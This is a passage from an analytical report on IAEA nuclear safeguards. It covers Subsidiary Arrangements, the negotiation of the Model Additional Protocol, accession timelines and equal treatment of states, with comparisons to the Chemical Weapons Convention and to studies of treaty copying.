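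Negotiators can also move terms between the two parts. In a paper on the United Kingdom's Subsidiary Arrangements, the European Commission (1979) explained that certain coordination arrangements would go into the individual facility attachments rather than being set out in general form in the introduction. The United Kingdom is a nuclear-weapon state with a different kind of agreement, but its Subsidiary Arrangements had the same structure.

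Article 40 requires both sides to make every effort to bring the Subsidiary Arrangements into force within 90 days of the agreement's entry into force. This schedule is tight because the model General Part gives a state 60 days to complete the design questionnaires for its existing plants. If the state uses all 60, only 30 days remain to examine the designs, choose the strategic points and agree on an attachment for every plant. Both sides must consent to a later date, but the agreement sets no specific penalty for missing the target. Under IAEA guidance, states with a small quantities protocol must still conclude Subsidiary Arrangements, but the deadline does not apply to them.

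Safeguards can begin without the Subsidiary Arrangements, because the Agency may apply the agreement's procedures to the material in its inventory as soon as the agreement takes effect. Both sides still have reasons to finish the Arrangements. Inspectors have wider access until the list of strategic points exists, which matters to a state that wants to limit them. The Agency can install equipment and apply seals only "if so agreed and specified in the Subsidiary Arrangements". These incentives are probably strongest for a country with large commercial plants.

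### What outsiders can compare

The IAEA does not publish completed Subsidiary Arrangements. In an article on its agreement with the Euratom states, it called the facility attachment "a confidential document used for all safeguards Agreements". This confidentiality follows from the protection of commercial secrets that West Germany, Japan and others had demanded. With the state's consent, the IAEA can publish some summary information. Under the model General Part, this includes approximate totals of nuclear material and a list of the facilities that contain it, with details such as a reactor's power, but not inspection frequencies, strategic points or loss thresholds.

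Anyone can therefore check whether two states signed the same agreement, but not whether inspectors visit two similar plants equally often. There is some evidence that the Agency tries to treat states alike. Rockwood reports that it aims to keep the Subsidiary Arrangements standardised while allowing for technical differences between states, and that since 1990 it has put the same financial provisions into all of them. When the Board changed the rule on design information in 1992, the Agency began adapting every state's Subsidiary Arrangements. Some variation is unavoidable, since a reactor and a reprocessing plant need different inspections. But a government that suspects a rival got easier terms cannot read the rival's attachments to check, and neither can an outside researcher.

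## How was the Model Additional Protocol written, and what does it require?

In 1991, after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the IAEA learned that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme while inspectors were visiting its declared facilities under comprehensive safeguards. Some of the work had taken place at the inspected facilities, in buildings next to the ones inspectors were entering, according to the first volume of *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010).

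Iraq had broken its agreement by concealing nuclear material, but inspectors who kept to the agreement had little chance of noticing. INFCIRC/153 essentially confined them to certain points in declared facilities and entitled the Agency to little information about the rest of the country. Industrial states had demanded these limits in 1970 to protect trade secrets, but the limits also helped Iraq hide its weapons programme.

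### What the Agency could do without a new agreement

The Secretariat began reviewing the system soon after the Director General reported Iraq's non-compliance to the Board in August 1991. It had to work out how much it could change under agreements that states had already signed. In February 1995 it described two ways of reading those agreements, as Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck (2010) recount in the second volume of the same *Review*. The agreements might imply whatever powers the Agency needed to carry out any duty it had to check for undeclared material, or they might give it only the powers they spelled out.

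Spain suggested that the Board could settle the matter by declaring a wider interpretation. Egypt preferred a restrictive one. The Secretariat was cautious, because a safeguards agreement has two parties and the Agency cannot decide its meaning alone. The Secretariat therefore divided its proposals into measures it could take at once and measures that needed new consent. The table gives the main examples.

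| Subject | Existing agreements were enough | New authority was needed |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Work that uses nuclear material | Work that does not use nuclear material |
| Environmental samples | Places inspectors could already enter | Other places |
| Visits without notice | Some routine inspections at strategic points | Other places on the same site |
| Industry | Early designs of new nuclear plants | Equipment factories, uranium mines and exports of equipment |

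The Secretariat at first proposed to let each state choose how to grant the new authority, whether by extending its Subsidiary Arrangements, exchanging letters with the Agency or signing a protocol. The European Union wanted identical terms for all the states concerned. The United States would have accepted different legal forms if the content was the same. By November 1995 the Secretariat had drafted a single protocol, which avoided a long argument over existing powers and the risk that different documents would come to mean different things.

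### Committee 24

In June 1996 the Board created Committee 24 to turn the Secretariat's third draft into a model that states could accept. The Committee held at least 53 meetings between July 1996 and April 1997, and its chairman produced three further drafts. The Board approved the result without change on 15 May 1997. *Creation of the Model Additional Protocol*, a paper from Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, attributes the speed to the Committee starting with a fairly complete draft.

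Rosenthal and colleagues also consider American leadership essential, but their review had American government funding, and the Committee's records show that Germany supplied much of the compromise wording. Those records are summaries that omit private talks, so they are better evidence of who proposed a clause than of why others accepted it.

The Secretariat could also draw on field trials of the new measures. When delegates called a procedure impractical, the Secretariat could sometimes tell them how it had worked at real sites.

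### What states must declare

Under INFCIRC/153, a state reports mainly on nuclear material. The Secretariat also wanted to learn about activities that could take place before any nuclear material was involved. It told the Committee that a state could take research on gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium, to a very advanced stage without using any.

The draft required each state to describe fuel-cycle research that it "owned, funded or authorized". It also required a state to describe all research on enrichment, reprocessing and waste treatment, whoever did it. Germany objected that many companies and scientific bodies did such work without having to register it or obtain a licence. Japan said governments usually couldn't obtain this information from private firms or guarantee its accuracy.

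The final text treats state-backed and private research differently. Article 2.a.(i) requires a general description of research that the state funds, specifically authorises or controls, or that someone carries out on its behalf. For private research on enrichment, reprocessing and certain wastes, Article 2.b.(i) requires the state only to make "every reasonable effort" to provide the information. Other private research, such as work on reactor design, does not have to be reported if it uses no nuclear material. Mexico warned that "every reasonable effort" could create loopholes. Britain and the chairman replied that it implied a serious obligation, but the article does not define how much effort is enough.

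The draft would also have required "present annual production and approximate annual production capacity" for factories making specified nuclear equipment. The United States wanted both figures because a large gap between them might indicate undeclared activities. Belgium said firms would be reluctant to release production figures, and Germany thought orders of magnitude would be enough. Article 2.a.(iv) requires only the "scale of operations" at each location engaged in one of the 15 activities listed in Annex I.

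The draft list included three materials with both nuclear and other uses (beryllium, boron-10 and tritium), but the final list did not. Japan argued that a system that prevented atomic bombs did not need to track tritium, because tritium was useful for hydrogen bombs, which nobody could build without first having an atomic bomb. Supporters of listing tritium replied that it could also boost an atomic bomb, and that a reasonably competent country could make a boosted bomb at its first attempt. They had the better technical argument, but too few delegations supported them. The chairman instead encouraged states to provide the information voluntarily.

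Under the draft, states would have reported export licence approvals for equipment and, where available, actual exports and imports. China pointed out that an approved export may never take place. Under Article 2.a.(ix) of the final text, a state reports each export of an item in Annex II, including where the buyer intends to use it. The importing state confirms the information only if the Agency asks.

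States must also submit their approved general plans for the next ten years of their nuclear fuel cycle. Together, these submissions are called the expanded declaration.

### Where inspectors may go

The protocol's term for visits beyond ordinary inspections is complementary access. The Secretariat's draft listed the places inspectors could enter but gave no purpose for visiting most of them. Japan, Egypt and Brazil wanted to allow access only to resolve questions and inconsistencies in a state's information, and Brazil wanted the inconsistency to be "significant". The United States replied that the Agency needed largely unrestricted access at nuclear sites to make sure that no building was being used for secret work. Iraq had used buildings in this way, and the Agency had not known of any inconsistency there to ask about.

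Many governments also disliked how the Agency carried out ordinary inspections, because they thought inspectors sometimes worked through every material balance area without considering whether each check was useful. Article 4 therefore provides that the Agency "shall not mechanistically or systematically seek to verify" the expanded declaration. The text defines neither adverb, and Rosenthal and colleagues found that some delegations did not understand the difference between them.

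The final rules depend on the type of place.

| Place | When the Agency may go | What inspectors may do | If the state cannot provide access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any place on a nuclear site | On a selective basis, to check for undeclared material and activities | Look around, take environmental samples, measure radiation and apply seals | No exception |
| Declared places elsewhere with nuclear material or ore | As on a nuclear site | Look around, take samples, count and measure material, and examine records | No exception |
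| Decommissioned facilities | To confirm that they are still out of use | As on a nuclear site | No exception |
| Other declared places, such as equipment factories | To resolve a question or inconsistency | Look around, take environmental samples, measure radiation and examine relevant records | Every reasonable effort to satisfy the Agency by other means |
| Anywhere else the Agency specifies | To resolve a question or inconsistency | Take environmental samples, then look around and measure radiation if the samples do not settle the matter | Every reasonable effort at adjacent places or by other means |

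The Committee rejected Brazil's word "significant" because a state could have delayed a visit by arguing about significance. It also did not support a Korean proposal to limit some environmental sampling to questions arising from the state's own information and earlier visits. The Secretariat objected that this limit would exclude published sources. Under the protocol, the Agency can use any information it has to identify a question, including the kind of outside tip that had worried Australia in 1970.

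Laboratories examine environmental samples, which can be air, water, soil, vegetation or wipes from surfaces, for traces of nuclear work. The Secretariat also wanted to take samples across wide areas, but China said nobody had yet shown that this was feasible or effective. Several European governments saw a problem where borders were close and rivers ran through countries with different nuclear industries. Germany proposed the compromise in Article 9, under which the Agency may not seek access for wide-area sampling until the Board has approved the technique and its procedures, and must then consult the state. Belgium questioned accepting a binding clause before anyone knew its full implications, but the clause means states won't have to amend their protocols if the technique becomes useful.

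### How much notice

The Secretariat's draft required inspectors to give 24 hours' notice, except for other buildings on a site where they were already present. Japan, Belgium and Germany at first wanted 24 hours in every case, and Egypt and Syria wanted at least 48. One practical difficulty was that the officials escorting inspectors might have no right to enter the other buildings themselves.

The Secretariat gave the example of an inspector who asks what is behind a door in a control room. It would be unreasonable to make the inspector wait a day to find out. In the field trials, inspectors who asked at very short notice to see other places on a site got access within 15 minutes in 34 of 35 cases. This result probably helped the Secretariat's case, though the states in the trials had agreed to take part and had little reason to obstruct a visit.

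Article 4.b generally requires the Agency to give at least 24 hours' notice before access. If inspectors are already on a site for an inspection or to verify its design, the Agency can reduce the notice for any other place on that site to two hours, or less in "exceptional circumstances". The notice must be in writing and give the reasons for access. A secret plant far from any declared site is harder to investigate because the Agency first needs a reason to ask about the place.

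### Protecting secrets

Managed access lets inspectors into a place while keeping certain information from them. The Secretariat's draft allowed it "due to safety reasons, or to protect proprietary or commercially sensitive information". Germany said this left out centrifuge designs, which it had agreed with the United States, Britain and the Netherlands to keep secret to prevent proliferation. Germany also proposed covering "classified" information, but the Netherlands objected that a state could then label anything it liked as classified.

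Article 7 added proliferation-sensitive information and physical protection to the draft's reasons for managed access, but left out classified information and national security. Managed access must not prevent the activities needed for "credible assurance of the absence of undeclared nuclear material and activities". The state decides which information is commercially sensitive, and the Agency decides which activities are necessary. The Agency's authority to decide this appears only in the Committee's records. Greece wanted it in the article, but the chairman thought the general understanding was sufficient.

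Governments were also concerned about what the Agency's staff might do with the information they received. The draft promised a "stringent regime governing the handling of commercial and industrial secrets" but gave no details. Japan pointed out that the Chemical Weapons Convention had a whole annex on confidentiality. Spain wanted the text to deal with the Agency's responsibility for leaks, while Korea suggested a small commission of states to supervise the rules. Article 15 of the protocol requires rules for handling information, conditions of employment for staff and procedures for breaches. The Board approves these rules and reviews them periodically. The Committee kept the detailed procedures out of the protocol so that the Agency could update them without amending every state's treaty.

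### Constitutions and private property

INFCIRC/153 deals mostly with regulated nuclear plants, where governments already have powers of entry. The protocol extended access to private laboratories and factories, and potentially to any building in the country. For places without nuclear material, the Secretariat's draft required the state to give access "taking into account any constitutional obligations" concerning property rights, searches and seizures.

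Germany and several others wanted to extend this qualification to every location. Algeria wanted to make declarations subject to national legislation too. The Secretariat replied that a state could then legislate in a way that neutralised the protocol. Australia argued that a government could not sign a treaty and then use its domestic circumstances to avoid its obligations.

The Committee removed every reference to constitutions. The preamble mentions respect for "the rights of individuals", but the Committee rejected an Egyptian paragraph on constitutional obligations and sovereignty. France observed that the model could not be adapted to each country's constitution. The compromise allows for legal differences through one clause that applies to every state. Under this clause, a state that is unable to provide access must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the Agency by other means.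 This exception does not cover places with nuclear material. Elsewhere, a state with no constitutional difficulty gets the same flexibility as Germany.

### Changes without each state's consent

The draft let inspectors use other "objective measures" that had proved technically feasible. Algeria, Argentina and four other governments wanted each state to agree before the Agency used a new technique on its territory. Germany replied that applying some measures only in certain states would be unacceptable. Under Article 6, the Agency needs the Board's agreement and must consult the state before using a new technique at declared locations, but it does not need the state's consent. At places the state has not declared, the Agency needs the state's agreement to use new techniques.

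Updating the lists of activities and equipment raised a similar problem. Egypt wanted each state to approve any change, while Spain and Mexico wanted the General Conference to do so. Belgium worried about changes made while it had no seat on the Board but also wanted to avoid an "à la carte" protocol, so it proposed a committee of experts open to all members. Under Article 16, the Board can change the lists on the advice of such a group, and the changes bind every state with the protocol four months later. A state that signs therefore cannot block a change, though it can send an expert to the group to argue its case.

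### How the protocol fits the existing agreement

A state must have a safeguards agreement before it can conclude an additional protocol. The Secretariat's draft included the sentence "The Protocol shall be an integral part of the Safeguards Agreement". Some members of Euratom worried that this wording would affect how they and Euratom divided responsibilities. Germany and Belgium wanted to keep it so that the agreement's rules on amendment and duration would clearly apply to the protocol.

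Under Article 1, the provisions of the existing safeguards agreement apply to the protocol where they are relevant and compatible, and the protocol prevails if the two conflict. The protocol therefore lasts as long as the agreement, and the IAEA keeps its right to make special inspections. The Committee recorded that Article 1 left open how Euratom and its members would share the work.

### Who must take the whole text

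The first drafts covered only states with comprehensive agreements. Many of these states did not want the five nuclear-weapon states to be fully exempt from the new measures, and acceptance by Germany and Japan in particular depended on what the five would do. India wanted the model to apply only to states with comprehensive agreements, and the nuclear-weapon states at first wanted its title to limit it in the same way.

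Belgium proposed a foreword in which nuclear-weapon states would identify the measures they could apply. In January 1997 Britain presented a version that it said was the most the five nuclear-weapon states would accept. Australia tried to require these states to consult the Agency about which measures they chose, but the chairman dropped the requirement after China and Russia objected. Before the Board approved the model, all five states told it which measures they would accept. Rosenthal and colleagues believe there would have been no consensus without these commitments.

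The final foreword has a different instruction to the Director General for each class of state:

- **States with comprehensive agreements.** Their protocols "shall contain all of the measures in this Model Protocol".
- **Nuclear-weapon states.** Their agreements include the measures "that each nuclear-weapon State has identified" as useful for non-proliferation and efficiency, and as consistent with its duties under the NPT.
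- **Other states.** The Director General negotiates with those "prepared to accept measures provided for in the Model Protocol". Egypt, Syria and Jordan wanted to delete "that are prepared", but the Committee kept it, so these states can decline.

INFCIRC/153 had been a "basis" for negotiation. The chairman's January 1997 draft used the same word for the new model, but he changed it to "standard" after discussion. This time the Board also approved the treaty articles, with blanks for the state's name and its existing agreement. Negotiators therefore have no authority to trade away a measure when dealing with a state that has a comprehensive agreement.

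The foreword is an instruction from the Board to its own Director General, so it does not oblige a state to sign. A protocol binds a state only if that state concludes one. Some late changes to the wording, such as a reference to protocols "that are to be concluded", could suggest a duty to accept, but nobody proposed such a duty and the Committee did not debate one. Rosenthal and colleagues consider any implied obligation ambiguous at most.

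A state with a comprehensive agreement can choose whether to accept the protocol but not which of its measures to accept, because the Agency is also a party and can decide which terms it will offer. The state cannot, for example, accept the declarations and leave out access to undeclared places. If it objects strongly enough to one article, it can only refuse the whole protocol, and the Agency then does not get the measures the state would have accepted.

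## Did standard texts make accession faster?

Agreements based on each model text followed within months, which is quick for treaties about inspection. The Board adopted the guidelines in INFCIRC/153 on 20 April 1971 and approved the first agreements based on them, with Finland and Austria, seven weeks later, on 9 June. It approved the Model Additional Protocol on 15 May 1997, and Australia signed a protocol four months later, on 23 September.

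First adopters are a poor test of whether standard texts made accession faster, because governments that sign first usually have the fewest doubts. Even Finland and Austria had further steps to complete after the Board approved their agreements. According to the IAEA's *Conclusion of Safeguards Agreements, Additional Protocols and Small Quantities Protocols* (2023), Finland's agreement took effect on 9 February 1972 and Austria's on 23 July 1972, more than thirteen months after the Board approved Austria's.

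In the same list, the agreements with Bulgaria, Iraq, Malaysia and New Zealand took effect on 29 February 1972, and those with Denmark, Greece and Norway on 1 March. The NPT's deadline for most of its early parties fell at exactly that time, so these governments were almost certainly hurrying to meet it. A ready-made text probably helped the Secretariat meet the demand, but it does not explain why seven agreements took effect within two days.

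The larger industrial states took much longer. West Germany, Italy and the other Euratom members concluded their joint agreement on 5 April 1973, but it did not take effect until 21 February 1977. Japan had said it would wait for them, and its own agreement took effect that December. West Germany and Japan needed more than five years to become bound by the terms of INFCIRC/153, although they had done as much as anyone to shape it.

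### Where the time went

Additional protocols (APs) can be examined more closely because the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024) lists the dates of Board approval, signature and entry into force for most of them. The table shows ten states.

| State | Board approval | Signature | Entry into force | Longest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia | 11 Sept. 2019 | 18 Sept. 2019 | 18 Sept. 2019 | Approval to signature: 7 days |
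| Indonesia | 20 Sept. 1999 | 29 Sept. 1999 | 29 Sept. 1999 | Approval to signature: 9 days |
| Australia | 23 Sept. 1997 | 23 Sept. 1997 | 12 Dec. 1997 | Signature to entry into force: 80 days |
| Japan | 25 Nov. 1998 | 4 Dec. 1998 | 16 Dec. 1999 | Signature to entry into force: 1 year |
| Germany | 11 June 1998 | 22 Sept. 1998 | 30 April 2004 | Signature to entry into force: 5 years 7 months |
| United States | 11 June 1998 | 12 June 1998 | 6 Jan. 2009 | Signature to entry into force: 10 years 7 months |
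| Philippines | 23 Sept. 1997 | 30 Sept. 1997 | 26 Feb. 2010 | Signature to entry into force: 12 years 5 months |
| Timor-Leste | 11 Sept. 2007 | 6 Oct. 2009 | 25 Sept. 2024 | Signature to entry into force: 15 years |
| Cabo Verde | 16 June 2005 | 7 Sept. 2022 | 7 Sept. 2022 | Approval to signature: 17 years 3 months |
| Algeria | 14 Sept. 2004 | 16 Feb. 2018 | Not by the end of 2024 | Approval to signature: 13 years 5 months |

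The full list has the same pattern as these ten, which include some extreme cases. At the end of 2024, 116 states had a protocol in force that they had concluded separately from the Euratom group. Their median time was about three months from Board approval to signature and more than sixteen months from signature to entry into force. Only 22 took more than a year to sign, while 64 took more than a year to bring the protocol into force after signing.

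Australia, Armenia, Georgia, the Philippines and Uruguay come close to a controlled comparison. The Board approved protocols for all five on 23 September 1997, based on the same model, and all five had signed within a week. Australia's protocol took effect in 80 days, Georgia's in nearly six years, Uruguay's and Armenia's in between six and seven years, and the Philippines' in more than twelve. The wording of the protocol can't explain those differences.

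For 34 of the 116 states, the protocol took effect on the day of signature. This is possible if a government needs no parliamentary approval or gets it before signing. Cabo Verde's seventeen years between Board approval and signature may therefore include domestic steps that the Philippines took after signing. The time from Board approval to signature and the time from signature to entry into force are therefore not strictly comparable between countries, although both come after the Board has approved the text.

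### How many states have joined

The totals below come from the entry-into-force dates in the two IAEA lists, with later additions. Some are minimums because, for several EU members, the lists give only the date the state joined Euratom's agreement or protocol, not the date of its own earlier agreement or protocol. The figures for comprehensive safeguards agreements (CSAs) also leave out states that no longer exist, such as East Germany.

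| Date | CSAs in force | APs in force |
|---|---|---|
| End of 1972 | at least 15 | none |
| End of 1980 | at least 63 | none |
| End of 1990 | at least 84 | none |
| End of 2000 | at least 123 | at least 11 |
| End of 2010 | at least 167 | at least 102 |
| End of 2020 | 176 | 136 |
| End of 2024 | 183 | 143 |
| June 2026 | at least 185 | at least 146 |

The latest additions are all small or poor states. Saint Vincent and the Grenadines brought a protocol into force in 2025, and Guinea and Somalia each brought an agreement and a protocol into force in 2026, as the EU (2026) noted in a statement to the Board that June. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) counted three NPT states without a CSA in mid-2025. Guinea and Somalia were two of them, and Equatorial Guinea is the third. The Board first approved an agreement for Equatorial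 Guinea in June 1986 and approved another in the year to June 2025.

Nearly all the states that owe a CSA now have one, but this took more than fifty years under a treaty that gave governments eighteen months. APs spread to about a hundred states in their first thirteen years, even though the AP is voluntary (Mayhew, *The Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol*). However, more states were in a position to adopt the AP, because well over a hundred already had the CSA that it supplements.

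### Delays that a common text cannot remove

Signing a protocol commits the executive, but in many countries the legislature must also approve it. In the United States, the Senate gave its consent in 2004, nearly six years after signature. Congress passed the implementing law in 2006, and the protocol took effect in January 2009. The Euratom protocol could not take effect until every participating state and Euratom had given notice, so Germany and the others had to wait for the slowest government.

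Countries often need a new law because the protocol applies to private firms and laboratories that nuclear regulation may not cover. The model makes no exceptions for national constitutions, so each country has to do this legal work itself.

The model protocol lets a state apply it provisionally before ratifying it, so a delay in ratification need not delay inspectors' access. Iran signed in December 2003 and began provisional application on 16 January 2016, which gave inspectors five years of additional access they would not otherwise have had. The IAEA records that the protocol has not been in use there since 23 February 2021. Iran's government was able to end provisional application by its own choice, and the protocol has never entered into force there.

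Some governments have enough lawyers and nuclear specialists to join but have not done so. Argentina, Brazil and Egypt all have CSAs, but none had submitted an AP for the Board's approval by the end of 2024. Brazil and Egypt had argued in the Committee for narrower access than the model allows. North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985, but its CSA took effect only in April 1992, even though the standard text was available throughout.

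Small states have a different difficulty. IAEA treaty records (2026) show that Guinea-Bissau signed its CSA in April 2013, and that both the agreement and the Additional Protocol took effect in June 2022. Timor-Leste signed both documents in 2009 and brought them into force in 2024. Each country has so little nuclear material that it qualifies for a small quantities protocol (SQP), which suspends most of the CSA's procedures, so neither seems to have had anything to gain by holding out. The delays probably occurred because a few officials were handling many treaties and this one was not urgent.

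The IAEA's dates give some support to that reading. Of the 116 states, 67 have SQPs. Of those 67, 19 took more than a year to sign after the Board's approval, compared with 3 of the other 49. But 26 of the 67 had a protocol that took effect on signature, compared with 8 of the 49. States with little to inspect were often slow to sign, but then had fewer domestic obstacles or had already dealt with them.

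Somalia shows how quickly the last steps can go. It had been a party to the NPT since 1970 without a CSA. The Board approved the texts in the year to June 2025. Abdullahi (2026), in *Somali Cabinet Approves Major Diplomatic Agreements and IAEA Nuclear Safeguards*, reported the cabinet's decision on 5 March 2026. Somalia signed on 23 March, and entry into force followed on 10 April, according to IAEA treaty records (2026). The standard text had already existed for half a century, so the change came from the Somali government's decision to use it.

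### Other reasons for joining quickly

Some of the growth in the totals has little to do with how the Agency drafts its agreements and comes partly from conditions that suppliers set. In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members export most of the world's nuclear equipment, agreed to require comprehensive safeguards from non-nuclear-weapon states that wanted to buy it. A country planning a reactor then had a commercial reason to conclude a CSA. Some suppliers also ask for an AP, and Hiroshima Prefecture (2026) lists this requirement among appropriate export controls. The United Arab Emirates signed a protocol in April 2009 and brought it into force in December 2010. Its nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States, also from 2009, made the protocol a condition for American exports.

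This explanation best fits countries with nuclear plans. It can't explain why Burkina Faso signed a protocol a month after the Board approved it in 2003 and brought it into force the same day.

Such states gave up very little by joining, because they expected few inspections and had little to report. By the IAEA's count, 99 states had operative SQPs in mid-2025, more than half of all states with CSAs. The total therefore overstates what standard texts achieved, since many signatories would have had little to bargain about under any system.

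The Agency also helps states to join. Its plan of action includes legal and technical advice, visits and seminars, especially for countries with substantial nuclear activities. In the year to June 2025, its staff visited Sierra Leone and took part in events for Brunei Darussalam, Guinea, Micronesia and the Solomon Islands. Guinea joined the following year, but it had signed in 2011, and the seminar may have been only a small part of the reason. The Agency's COMPASS programme helps governments build their accounting systems and safeguards authorities. In November 2026 the head of the safeguards department reported that the programme had completed its first regular cycle, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

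The effects of assistance and standard texts on the speed of accession are difficult to separate. A lawyer who has explained the protocol to officials in Guinea can use nearly the same explanation in Sierra Leone, because the measures are the same. If every country had its own terms, the Agency would need more people to give the same help.

### How much was due to the text?

A common text should save the most time before Board approval, while the two sides negotiate the agreement's contents. The status lists don't show when those talks began, so the three-month median from approval to signature doesn't measure how long negotiation took. A short interval may only mean that a government had settled everything before approval.

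Once the Board had approved them, individually tailored protocols were signed about as fast as uniform ones. The nuclear-weapon states chose which measures of the model to accept, so their protocols differ, yet the United States, Russia and Britain each signed the day after the Board's approval. India, which also has its own terms, signed in ten weeks. The tailored protocols were slower after signature, taking more than two years to enter into force in all five nuclear-weapon states and India. But many states that had accepted the whole model also took more than two years, and disagreement about terms is unlikely to have caused a delay that began after both sides had signed.

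There is no good comparison group from before 1971 either. Japan's 1959 uranium agreement did not obviously take longer than the early Additional Protocols, but it covered only one reactor.

The better evidence for the standard text is the number of agreements the Agency could handle together. On 16 June 2005 the Board approved protocols for Cabo Verde, Comoros, Fiji, Honduras, Liechtenstein and North Macedonia. Its members had known the contents since 1997, so they could concentrate on whether to approve the protocols instead of working through six sets of inspection rights. Entry into force then took thirteen months for Fiji, under two years for North Macedonia, under four for Comoros, ten for Liechtenstein, twelve for Honduras and seventeen for Cabo Verde.

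Standard texts probably reduced drafting and let a small staff deal with many governments at once. The dates are consistent with this but don't prove it, and they can't be used to estimate how many months a typical state saved. They show much more clearly that most of the recorded delay came after approval, when uniform wording made little visible difference.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

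The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in January 1993, contains its own inspection rules in a long Verification Annex, so inspections can begin without a second treaty like the CSA. A state that ratifies the Convention also accepts the annex. It becomes bound by both thirty days later, and must declare any chemical weapons and related facilities within another thirty days.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state is legally bound by the inspection rules as soon as it becomes a party. The same rules bound 87 states when the Convention took effect on 29 April 1997. By contrast, an NPT state could be a party for years without any inspection duties in practice, as Somalia was.

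Details still differ from site to site, and the Chemical Weapons Convention leaves these to facility agreements between the state and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which carries out the inspections. These agreements resemble the attachments in the IAEA's Subsidiary Arrangements, and the Convention's annex requires them to follow models that the member states have approved. Whether a plant needs an agreement depends on the risk. Plants that make Schedule 2 chemicals, which have some commercial uses but could be turned into weapons fairly directly, need one unless both sides consider it unnecessary. Plants that make Schedule 3 chemicals, which industry produces in large quantities, need one only if the state asks. Inspectors can make an initial visit before the agreement exists to collect the information it needs, so slow negotiations do not keep them out.

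National law remained an obstacle. The United States ratified the Convention in April 1997 and was legally bound at once, because the rules were in the treaty itself. But it did not pass its implementing act until October 1998, and inspections of its commercial chemical plants began only in 2000. The act also lets the President refuse an inspection on grounds of national security, an exception that the Convention does not contain.

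The Convention's quick start also followed a long negotiation in Geneva, from 1980 to 1992, and it could not take effect until 65 states had ratified it. The NPT left the inspection terms for later, so it could enter into force in 1970, before anyone had agreed on them. States with chemical industries had another reason to join the Convention, because from 2000 its members could no longer trade Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members. By 2018 the Convention had 193 parties. Trade restrictions and the end of the Cold War probably account for part of that number, so the comparison with the NPT is better evidence about the gap between joining a treaty and being bound by its inspection terms than about how many states a single text will attract.

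## Did standard texts treat states equally?

Several important governments made equal treatment a condition of ratifying the NPT, but equal treatment can mean different things. A government might want a say in drafting the terms, the same wording that its rivals signed, the same amount of inspection in practice, or the same duties for powerful states as for weak ones. The standard texts gave most non-nuclear-weapon states the same wording. States had less equal influence over the drafting, the amount of inspection varied widely between countries, and the five nuclear-weapon states never took on the same duties.

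### A say in the drafting

Every IAEA member could attend the Safeguards Committee in 1970, and about half of them did. Committee 24, which wrote the Model Additional Protocol, was also open to members without a seat on the Board. Before it met, the Secretariat spent a year consulting governments informally on the draft, according to the IAEA's *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013).

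The right to attend did not give every state the same influence. In 1970 the industrial states could threaten to stay out of the NPT, while the small states that had already ratified it had given up that leverage. The long series of meetings must also have been difficult for a government with two or three diplomats in Vienna.

States that joined later could change very little. Timor-Leste became independent in 2002, five years after the Board had approved the Model Additional Protocol. It had the usual choices about amendment and entry into force, but none about what inspectors could see. South Africa joined the NPT in 1991, but it benefited from a mining exemption that it had helped to write while still outside the treaty.

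### Who writes the models in other treaties

Researchers have studied trade and investment treaties to see whether powerful states write the models that others sign. They measure how much text one treaty shares with another.

*Mapping the Universe of International Investment Agreements* (Alschner and Skougarevskiy 2016) compared more than 2,100 agreements containing about 24,000 articles. The program used cuts each text into overlapping strings of five characters and counts how many strings two texts share (Alschner 2016, *Emerging Voices*). "Shall be permitted" and "shall not be permitted" contain 21 different strings between them and share 11. The other 10 appear in only one of the phrases, so the distance between them is 10/21, or 0.48, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common).

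They found that rich countries' treaties closely followed those countries' own models, while poorer countries had signed a variety of texts. Britain's 110 investment treaties, concluded between 1975 and 2009, were the most consistent of any country's. Alschner concluded that developed countries tend to make the rules and developing countries tend to accept them. In a reply, the legal scholar Joel Trachtman pointed out that the method can miss differences in meaning, since adding "not" to a clause reverses its meaning but leaves much of its text the same.

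Trade agreements are also heavily copied, but the reason is less clear. Allee and Elsig (2015), in *Are the Contents of International Treaties Copied-and-Pasted?*, compared 211 bilateral agreements in 22,351 pairs, counting any run of at least five matching words. The median agreement took 69 per cent of its text from a single earlier one. Canada's agreement with Peru even included annexes listing the commitments of Colombia, with which Canada was negotiating at the same time.

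In most cases of the heaviest copying, a country reused its own earlier treaty. The country may have been imposing its terms on a new partner, or its officials may only have been saving time. The published study's abstract, reproduced in *Are the Contents of International Treaties Copied and Pasted?* (2019) on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, gives both explanations. Copying was most common among governments with few resources, which relied on existing templates, and among powerful states that wanted to spread their preferred rules.

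Peacock, Milewicz and Snidal, in *Boilerplate in International Trade Agreements*, tried to separate these motives. They studied 348 trade agreements from 1989 to 2009, of which 135 had labour clauses and 107 had environmental clauses. They scored each pair of clauses from 0 to 1 by their shared five-word sequences, counted a score of 0.50 or more as copying, and estimated what made copying more likely.

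Peacock and colleagues found that negotiators were more likely to copy a clause if it had already been copied often. If two agreements had no party in common, the odds of shared wording were about 80 per cent lower for labour clauses and 88 per cent lower for environmental ones. Having a high-income country in both agreements made no significant difference. They concluded that states copy mainly for efficiency, but noted that these clauses are mostly vague and hard to enforce, so powerful states may not have cared much about the wording. Governments care much more about inspectors' rights of entry, so the result may not apply to safeguards.

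Safeguards agreements also differ from these treaties because every state negotiates with the IAEA, which starts from the same draft each time. A rich country therefore can't bring its own model to a negotiation with a poor one. It can still influence the common model in committee, as West Germany and Japan did, and counting matching words would not reveal this.

### The same words and the Euratom problem

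Japan's demand for parity with Euratom shows why identical wording did not satisfy every government. If the IAEA worked through Euratom's inspectors, it might visit a Japanese fuel plant more often than a German competitor's. Japan and other industrial countries outside Euratom wanted the IAEA to give their national systems the same credit as Euratom's. The rules on national accounting in INFCIRC/153 partly met this demand, but Euratom still obtained an adapted agreement, with a protocol on how the two inspectorates would cooperate. Japan's 1977 agreement also has a protocol, on cooperation with Japan's national system. Japan thus came closer to equal treatment by adding to the standard text, which a country without its own inspectorate could hardly have done.

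### The same burden

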